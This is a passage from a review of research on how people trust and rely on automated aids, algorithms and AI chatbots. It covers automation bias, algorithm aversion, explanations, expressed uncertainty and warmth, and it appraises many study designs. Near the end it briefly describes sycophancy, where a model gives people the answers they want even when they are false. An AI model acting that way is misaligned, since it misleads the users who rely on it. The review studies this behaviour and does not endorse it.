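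Some people in the constant condition had automation that was always poor, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps steady performance let people in that condition settle on an opinion of the automation, whereas changes kept the others checking. The monitoring was not too difficult either, because participants detected failures very efficiently when it was their only task, whether reliability varied or not. The problem Parasuraman and colleagues found therefore arises when monitoring automation competes with other work for a person's attention.

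In the related experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman described earlier, even the group that did better missed nearly half of the automation's failures. Detection rates alone do not prove that people checked too little, however. If steering well mattered more than catching every malfunction, people may have used their limited attention sensibly even though they missed some.

Automation also fails far more often in these experiments than in service. If a malfunction occurs every minute and the automation misses one in ten, a participant will have three failures to catch in a 30-minute session, whereas an operator whose equipment fails once in two years may never have seen a failure. Frequent failures remind people to check, so experiments may understate how complacent operators become over months of trouble-free work. Students in a simulator also have much less to lose than a pilot, which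 could make them less careful, and a two-hour experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

### Automation bias

Mosier and Skitka divided the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

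In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer that announced important events and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to announce an event, its users missed it about 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed about 3% of the same events. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, users followed the advice about 65% of the time.

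The omission errors show that the computer had replaced the students' own monitoring, since students without the computer looked at the gauges and caught nearly everything. Students who made commission errors may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. The remedy depends on which happened, because making the gauges easier to read would help only students who had not looked. The same uncertainty arises when someone approves a dangerous command proposed by an AI agent.

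Professionals can also stop searching too early. Dzindolet and colleagues described an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which an automated aid suggested a poor route to some pilots. Many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no suggestion.

The timing of advice may also matter. In the soldier-spotting task described earlier, the students who preferred to be paid for their own answers had seen the detector's answers only after giving their own. In another version of the task, students saw the detector's answer first and had one of three detectors, which were correct 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Whichever detector they had, their error rate was 27% when it was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students relied on the detector too much when they saw its answer first and too little when they saw it last.

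But the two results are not strictly comparable. The 27% comes from answers to individual slides and includes mistakes students would have made without the detector. The evidence that they relied on it too little is a single choice about payment at the end. A student could be swayed by the detector on many slides and still prefer to be paid for her own work.

### False alarms and misses

The calculation for alarms in the previous section implies that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance in the narrow sense.

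Wickens, Dixon and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this with simulated drones in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). They compared four groups of participants and tracked where they looked. One group had no aid, one had an aid that was always right, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. In related drone experiments, participants handled system failures worse when the aid was prone to false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it was prone to misses. That fits the calculation, because an operator who can't rely on the aid to alert her has to keep looking away from her other work to check for failures.

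Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a less tidy pattern and published it in a journal the following year. Students did a tracking task while an aid monitored a system for failures. As expected, misses reduced only reliance, and Patton notes that they made participants glance at the monitored system more often while the aid was silent. But false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. In another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, each kind of error affected both behaviours. False alarms had a large effect on compliance and a small one on reliance, and for misses the sizes were reversed.

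False alarms can make people doubt an aid's silence, perhaps because someone who hears many of them decides that the whole system is poor, as Muir and Moray's operators did when one function of a component proved unreliable. Another possibility is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm is hard to overlook, but an operator who is busy elsewhere may never learn that the aid missed something.

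*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false alarms damage trust more than misses when both are equally noticeable. The 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. Trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the aid that gave false alarms. False alarms therefore do not seem to damage trust more than misses when people are equally aware of both. The result also helps to explain why the pooled correlation between trust and reliance is so low, since similar losses of trust went with different patterns of behaviour.

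However, comparing two faulty aids cannot show whether false alarms reduce reliance. Suppose people leave a silent aid alone 95% of the time when it is perfect, 85% when it gives false alarms and 60% when it misses dangers. Reliance is then higher with false alarms than with misses, as Jackson and colleagues found, but false alarms still reduce it by 10 percentage points compared with the perfect aid.

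Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm overall. The student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less, but their tracking improved. The paper concluded that more false alarms can be justified because systems prone to misses appear to harm performance. Dixon's team concluded the opposite, but the answer may depend on the task. An alert set to give more false alarms also misses less, so a pilot can safely ignore the traffic display when the alert is silent and concentrate on flying. This helps overall only if flying is difficult enough to need the extra attention and false alarms are quick to dismiss.

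### Losing trust and regaining it

People often begin with a high opinion of an aid and lose it when they see the aid make mistakes. In 2003, Dzindolet and co-workers reported three further studies with the soldier-spotting task. Students considered the detector trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why it might err, for example because the shading of a tree can look like a person, restored their trust and made them rely on the detector more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

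The explanation gave students a reason to excuse individual errors, but no information about how often the detector erred. A student who knows that trees can fool the detector still does not know whether it is wrong on one slide in ten or four in ten. She would need to compare its error rate with her own to decide whether to follow it.

The timing of errors also affects trust. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, participants steered a simulated farm vehicle while an imperfect aid warned them of collisions. The more recent the aid's errors, the less people trusted it and the less reliable they thought it was. People can therefore rate an aid higher if it makes ten mistakes in the first half-hour than if it makes the same ten in the last.

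Recent improvement did not always increase trust, however. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to judge which of two colours dominated a picture, with advice from an automated aid, over 300 trials. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust fell with it. For another, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still fell. Trust grew as the aid improved only in a third group, whose aid started at 70% reliability. With two colours to choose from, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and people who start with such an aid may stop paying attention to it before it improves. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people should not start using automation until it is sufficiently reliable.

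Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a similar experiment but asked participants to answer both before and after receiving the aid's advice. They recruited 139 people online and analysed 80, after excluding those whose first answers were so poor that they had probably not been trying. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. This time, trust hardly changed, whether the aid was improving or getting worse. Reliance followed the aid's reliability, but only slightly. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the worsening one. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

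Participants probably found it hard to notice the aid's improvement because they lacked feedback on their own performance. Consider someone who judges the colours correctly 70% of the time. If her mistakes and the aid's are unrelated, they agree on

.7 × .5 + .3 × .5 = 50%

of pictures when the aid is 50% reliable, and on 70% when it is always right. Even a perfect aid seems to her to be wrong on three pictures in ten. A more skilled person, who is right 90% of the time, would see agreement rise from 50% to 90%. This may be why reliability had a greater influence on trust in Rittenberg's experiments when people were more confident in themselves, provided that the confident ones really were better at the task.

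Her reliance could still rise with the aid's reliability, even if she learned nothing about the aid. She is right in 70% of their disagreements when the aid is 50% reliable, and in none when it is perfect. Suppose she is less sure of her wrong answers, so when the aid disagrees she gives up 60% of them but only 45% of her right ones. She would then switch in about 50% of disagreements with the 50% reliable aid and 60% with the perfect one, with no change in her opinion of it.

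## Experiments on algorithmic advice and AI explanations

Much automated advice comes from a formula rather than from equipment like an alarm or a pump controller. A university, for example, can fit a statistical model to past students' records and use it to forecast how new applicants will do. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that such models usually forecast better than people, and that professionals are often reluctant to use them. In the 2010s, experimenters began to test the reasons for this reluctance. Computer scientists later ran similar experiments with classifiers, AI models that sort cases into categories, such as genuine and fake reviews.

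### Losing faith in a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments on how people react to a model's mistakes. In one, 361 people played admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of several real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful each student had been compared with classmates. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

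People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the group that saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model's were off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by about 27. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. The same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

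Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it forecast expected 15. It actually got 6 right. With experience, people also lowered the number of states they expected to get right themselves, from about 17 to 8, but they actually got 2 right.

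Some people bet on themselves even though they rated the model as more likely to make a perfect forecast, and their choices are harder to defend. Among people who gave that rating, 45% of those who had seen the model perform bet on themselves, compared with 37% of those who had not. The difference is real but modest, and those in the second group who bet against the model had not seen it make any mistakes.

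Self-confidence also mattered, as it did for Lee and Moray's plant operators. In another of the experiments, some participants earned a bonus whenever a forecast came within 20 percentiles of the true value. They were more confident in themselves than people paid under stricter rules, but no more confident in the model, and they chose it less often.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study.

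Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of .45 and other people's advice .30. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore move to 174 on an algorithm's advice and to 177 on other people's. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when forecasting the chart positions of songs (.37 against .21) and how much one stranger would like another as a date (.38 against .26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

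People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still make too little use of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's estimate was based on the guesses of 314 others, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright, giving it a weight of 1. Those who received this estimate gave it a weight of .34. Those who received one random person's guess gave it a weight of .24, which was closer to the best weight for that advice, about .50.

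### Errors, alternatives and kinds of task

These findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues never showed their participants an algorithm's mistakes. They point out that people in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. Later writers nevertheless cited *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

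People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg's team repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. Of those choosing between the model and another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, but only 66% did when choosing between the model and their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion, as it may have been in the soldier-spotting task.

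Professionals may be especially attached to their own opinions. In another of Logg's experiments, 70 national security specialists gave advice less weight than 301 lay people did, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. They also forecast less accurately than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. But the accuracy result rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice put the chance of what then happened at only 12%.

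Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI over humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they considered it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than one of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to prefer AI for fraud detection but a person for therapy and job interviews.

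People would be expected to prefer an adviser they consider more capable, so the finding about personal treatment is more informative. Logg's dating experiment fits that finding less well because attraction is very personal, although the participants were predicting a stranger's taste, not choosing a partner for themselves.

Aversion to AI also seems to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and approached zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

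The reviews differ on robots, however. Qin's team found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body, but Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. All three reviews combine attitudes with behaviour and compare AI with humans, so they do not show whether people follow AI when it is right.

Some experiments have reduced people's aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that measures to reduce aversion work across different kinds of task, with an overall effect of 0.23. Such measures are useful if the algorithm is better than its users, but could do harm if it is worse.

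### Why explanations were expected to help

Many computer scientists hoped that people would trust AI systems appropriately if the systems explained their output. An explanation can support a correct prediction or expose a mistaken one. For example, if a classifier labels a beer review as positive and highlights the word "great" in "a great disappointment", the reader can see that the label is wrong. But Visser and colleagues note that in many studies, researchers assumed that explanations would increase trust and paid less attention to whether explanations helped people notice errors.

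Early experiments seemed encouraging, because people usually did better with an AI system that explained itself than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI would have done better still without the people. These are some of the results they collected:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51% correct | 87% | 75% |
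| Predicting income category | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in food | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When the AI is much more accurate than the people, following it more often will raise their score, even if they learn nothing about its mistakes. Suppose an explanation persuades people to switch to the AI's answer in ten more disagreements about fake reviews, without helping them tell good advice from bad. The AI in the table is right in roughly 87% of such disagreements, so they gain about nine correct answers and lose about one. If the people and the AI were equally accurate, the AI would be right in half of the disagreements, and the people would gain five correct answers and lose five.

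Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Their tasks included answering the law school questions and judging whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative. Some of the 1,626 participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation could be highlighted words, and for the law school questions it was a written argument.

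People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence figure did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people became more willing to accept its answer in both cases. Highlighting may also have discouraged careful reading. For example, a reader who saw highlighted praise at the start of a review could stop there and miss a complaint at the end.

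Bansal's team tried to prevent this by also highlighting words that supported the other answer. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided highlighting. The team then showed the other side only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

### Making people think and making answers easier to check

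In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggested that people rarely study each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, they form a general opinion of the AI and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The team borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions to make people think. In hospitals, this can be a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

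The experiment had 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of flavour similarity and carbohydrate saved. Buçinca's team tested three forms of cognitive forcing:

- Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it.
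- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for any company that wants to keep its customers. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, although those who avoid it may need more help.

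In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treated people as weighing the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing that effort.

Their participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money a correct answer earned. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. This may be why Bansal's highlighted words did not help, since a person still had to read the whole review to check the AI's answer.

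Whether people check an AI's answer depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the effort of checking. Raees and Papangelis give the example of an email to one's boss, which people have more reason to check than an AI's judgement of whether a tweet is positive. Many experiments use low-stakes tasks like judging tweets, so they may exaggerate how readily people accept wrong answers when the stakes are higher.

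### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than people alone when the people were. Compared with the better of the two alone, combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

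A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can recognise when the AI is wrong. People who are worse than the AI often override correct answers, as in the experiments on fake reviews. But the average also depends on which systems researchers chose to test, because when an AI is about as accurate as its users, as Bansal's was, each can correct the other's mistakes.

Doing as well as the better of the two is also a demanding standard. An employer can meet it by leaving every decision to the more accurate one, but only if it knows in advance which that is. A hospital that has not tested a new classifier on its own patients does not know this, so it may reasonably keep a doctor involved, even if the combination later turns out to be less accurate than the classifier alone.

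### Which measures improved reliance

Raees and Papangelis sorted the measures and conditions in their 22 studies by their effect on appropriate reliance.

| Effect | Measure or condition |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing; explanations that set out a deduction; a second opinion; attention to the effort of checking |
| Negative | Difficult tasks; a poor first impression of the AI; asking people to assess themselves; domain knowledge |
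| None | Explanations that use examples; explanations that show which features mattered; showing the AI's uncertainty |

Each entry in the table is based on at most three studies, and most are based on one. Some entries, such as difficult tasks, are circumstances rather than features a designer could add to an interface. Where the table says "None", two changes may have cancelled out, as with the example-based explanations mentioned earlier.

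The results may also differ for professionals, whom few of these studies tested. A radiologist might find a second opinion more useful than a crowd worker does, or might ignore it, as the national security specialists did. Researchers have rarely followed reliance over time, so they do not know whether someone who thinks hard during the first 30-second wait will still do so during the hundredth.

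## Experiments with chatbots and language models

Unlike a classifier, which returns a label, a chatbot writes prose. It can sound sure or doubtful, give reasons, cite sources, praise the user, or ask what she wants before it answers. Experimenters can change one of these features without changing the substance of the answer, and see whether trust or reliance changes. They usually plant errors as well, because a current LLM might get every question in a short test right, and they can measure overreliance only if the aid is sometimes wrong.

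### How readily people follow a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 359 people on seven questions whose obvious answers were wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10.

Of these people, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question and could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

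People with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including questions on which they never opened the chatbot.

People followed about 80% of the wrong answers they looked up, but this overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the planted wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. If they did no harm when the chat stayed closed, the drop was about 27 points on the questions where people opened it, which means that about 27 of every 100 wrong answers people looked up led them to miss a question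 they would otherwise have got right.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, but their accuracy, averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, rose only from 46% to 51%. Confidence did not fall detectably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for this behaviour, in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot followed its wrong answer in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 20%, people rejected the chatbot's answer and answered correctly, and in the remaining 7% they rejected it but were still wrong. These categories are based only on the answers people gave, so someone who worked through the puzzle, arrived at 10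 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

### When half of the answers are wrong

Shaw and Nave say themselves that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best policy. Their own figures bear this out. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the questions, and people treat it as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is

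31.5% + 39.5% × *p*

This exceeds the 45.8% accuracy people achieved alone when *p* is above about .36. Even a chatbot that was right half the time therefore helped slightly, and one that was right 95% of the time would have raised accuracy to 69%.

Making the chatbot wrong half the time gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, but it may also make the habit of copying answers without checking look worse than it is. A person who has found chatbots nearly always right about such puzzles has good reason to copy. If we judge her by her strategy, as described earlier, she has made no mistake until she has evidence that this chatbot is unusual. Still, the experiment shows that people who follow a chatbot out of habit will seldom notice when it becomes unreliable.

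In another experiment, 450 people took the test online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They had become better at telling good advice from bad, which few of the measures in the previous section achieved.

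| | Correct alone | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

However, the bonus and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so they had more to lose by following a chatbot that was wrong half the time. That chatbot raised accuracy by 7 points among people without the bonus and feedback, but did not raise it among those who had them. (The figures for working alone rest on one question per person, so a small gain or loss is possible.) People received the money and feedback together, so their effects cannot be separated, and the feedback alone would have shown people that the chatbot was often wrong.

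A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice still answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

People with higher trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. However, they rated their trust after the test, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on it.

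### Expressed uncertainty

A chatbot can prompt people to check an answer by sounding unsure of it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be. Every percentage is a multiple of four, as it would be if 25 people had judged each phrase, and in that case those two results differ by only four people.

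*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with an AI system's errors. One of these, an experiment run in 2023, tested expressions of doubt in answers from a search engine built on an LLM. In it, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up while doing so. Some had no AI. The rest saw the search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

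| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |

The 58% is how often people without the AI reached the same answer. Only the first-person version differed significantly from the AI that expressed no doubt. It roughly cancelled the harm the AI had done but did not make people more accurate than those who had no AI.

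The researchers had added the doubt at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedging helped because it led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, and a search can expose an error whatever prompted it. If a product hedged at random, people would waste much of this effort checking answers that were right.

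The same experiment shows how a trust questionnaire can miss a change in reliance. Doubt did not affect people's beliefs about how trustworthy the search engine was, but first-person doubt lowered their intention to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

Ideally, a model's wording would reflect its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. Suppose a model is 95% confident of one answer and 55% confident of another, but writes both in the same fluent style. A reader might reasonably give each an 85% chance of being right, and would then undertrust the first and overtrust the second. According to Blanchard and colleagues, matching an LLM's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. This can help only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts its errors. If the model is 95% confident of a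 false answer, wording that matches its confidence will make that answer more convincing.

Designers can also mark uncertainty on the screen. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared unmarked answers with answers that showed uncertainty for each word, for each step of the reasoning, or for the answer as a whole. People's confidence in the LLM's answers was about the same in all four groups, between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5. People who saw uncertainty for each word were more confident in their own final answers than people who saw it for each step.

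Marking uncertain information has a clearer benefit when the mark falls on an actual mistake. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used an LLM to choose between cars. For one large SUV, the LLM gave a very small figure for cargo space because it confused the measurements with the seats up and down. Few people asked a follow-up question when they saw the odd figure alone, but more did when a colour marked it as uncertain.

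### Explanations, sources and search results

LLMs explain their answers by default, so an experimenter has to remove the explanation to measure its effect. Kim and co-workers varied the explanations and sources in an LLM's answers to factual questions. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they often did with classifiers. Explanations also led people to rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers included sources or when they noticed inconsistencies within an answer.

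A link to a source seems to help readers check an LLM's answer more than an explanation does, because it gives them somewhere to check the claim. An explanation from the same LLM may only make the answer feel complete, since whatever led the model to a wrong answer can also lead it to a plausible argument for that answer.

Linked sources help people catch errors only if people read them. In the experiment with medical questions, people said they had drawn on the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant reported assuming that an answer was right if a link's title matched it. This may be why, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes, citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support.

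Search results can also change people's confidence in their own judgement. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people judged the accuracy of LLM answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. Those with web search results were more confident in their ratings of genuine answers than those without. People were least confident about the slightly false answers, which is sensible because a mostly true answer will agree with most of what a search turns up.

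### Warmth, personalisation and flattery

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether people are more likely to follow a chatbot if it has a friendly manner or remembers facts about them. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, asked questions of an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

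The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. The warm versions also praised people's questions and added emojis, and the personalised versions explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. One group used a version that was both warm and personalised, and another used one that was neither.

In each of the four groups, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54% to 60% of those who had approved it at first. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor personalisation detectably affected these decisions or trust in the assistant.

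Warmth and personalisation affected how much confidence people lost in the experts, with the plain assistant lowering it the most. Either trait alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a plain manner may have seemed more competent in a task that called for accuracy, though they did not test this.

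They also take their results to suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The design is too weak for that conclusion, because the assistant's advice always came last and no group heard its arguments from a person. People might have switched just as often after reading the same points in a newspaper. Since the budget had no right answer, the switches show that people were influenced, but not that they relied too much on the assistant.

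Praising someone's question is mild flattery. A sycophantic model goes further and gives people the answers they want, even false ones. The assistant in this experiment could not do that because it had no information about what anyone had decided. Agreement may have more effect than compliments, since Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which personalisation raised trust when the assistant's opinions matched those of users.

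Warmth could also do harm without changing how readily people follow advice. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and co-workers that training LLMs to sound warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, whatever its tone. If a warmer version gives 10 wrong answers in 100 instead of 5, they will accept 8 errors instead of 4. An experiment that used the same answers for both versions would still show no effect of warmth on reliance.

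### Clarifying questions

Many assistants now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. This should improve the answers, but it may also make users examine them less closely.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as finding a flat or buying a smart lock. Each task came with three fixed requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before answering, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and answered the other half at once. Each person received three responses, two of which broke one of the requirements. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the error by checking the response against them.

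| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Faulty responses in which the person named the error | 38% | 30% |

The questions raised acceptance of faulty responses about as much as acceptance of correct ones, so people relied on the assistant more without becoming more discerning. Their general trust in the assistant did not change.

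Part of this increase is harmless. When the assistant did not ask about a preference, the researchers chose one at random. Someone who wanted to install the lock herself might receive a plan that included an installer, and ask for a change without noticing that the date was wrong. The assistant's questions removed this reason to request changes, so people would have accepted more faulty responses even if they were just as alert to errors. The last row of the table is a better test of alertness, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

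Stronger evidence comes from within the group that answered the assistant's questions. People in this group named the error 23% of the time when it was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it was in a part it had not asked about. Someone who has said that she will install the lock herself, and sees that the plan reflects this, may be less inclined to check the delivery date in the same paragraph.

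### Warnings, and advice about health

The easiest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. For example, Kıyak and co-workers gave medical students ChatGPT for diagnostic problems, with or without its standard warning, and the warning did not detectably change how the students responded to the chatbot's advice.

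In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, people who read about the risks of using LLMs for health information trusted them less on every part of the questionnaire, but were no more confident about deciding when to use one. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the warnings and 3.97 without, which is not a significant difference. These ratings do not show how well people actually decide.

Other remedies give people something more specific to act on. Using law school questions and numerical estimates, Bo and co-workers tested a disclaimer, highlighting, and a format that implied the answer so that people had to work it out. Cabrera and co-workers told people where an AI system tends to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three fields. A nurse who reads "this chatbot often gets children's doses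 wrong" knows which answers to check, whereas "this chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to all of them. For this to work, someone must know where the system fails and revise the description whenever the model changes.

Telling people to look at sources has worked less well. Spearing and co-workers found that this kind of intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

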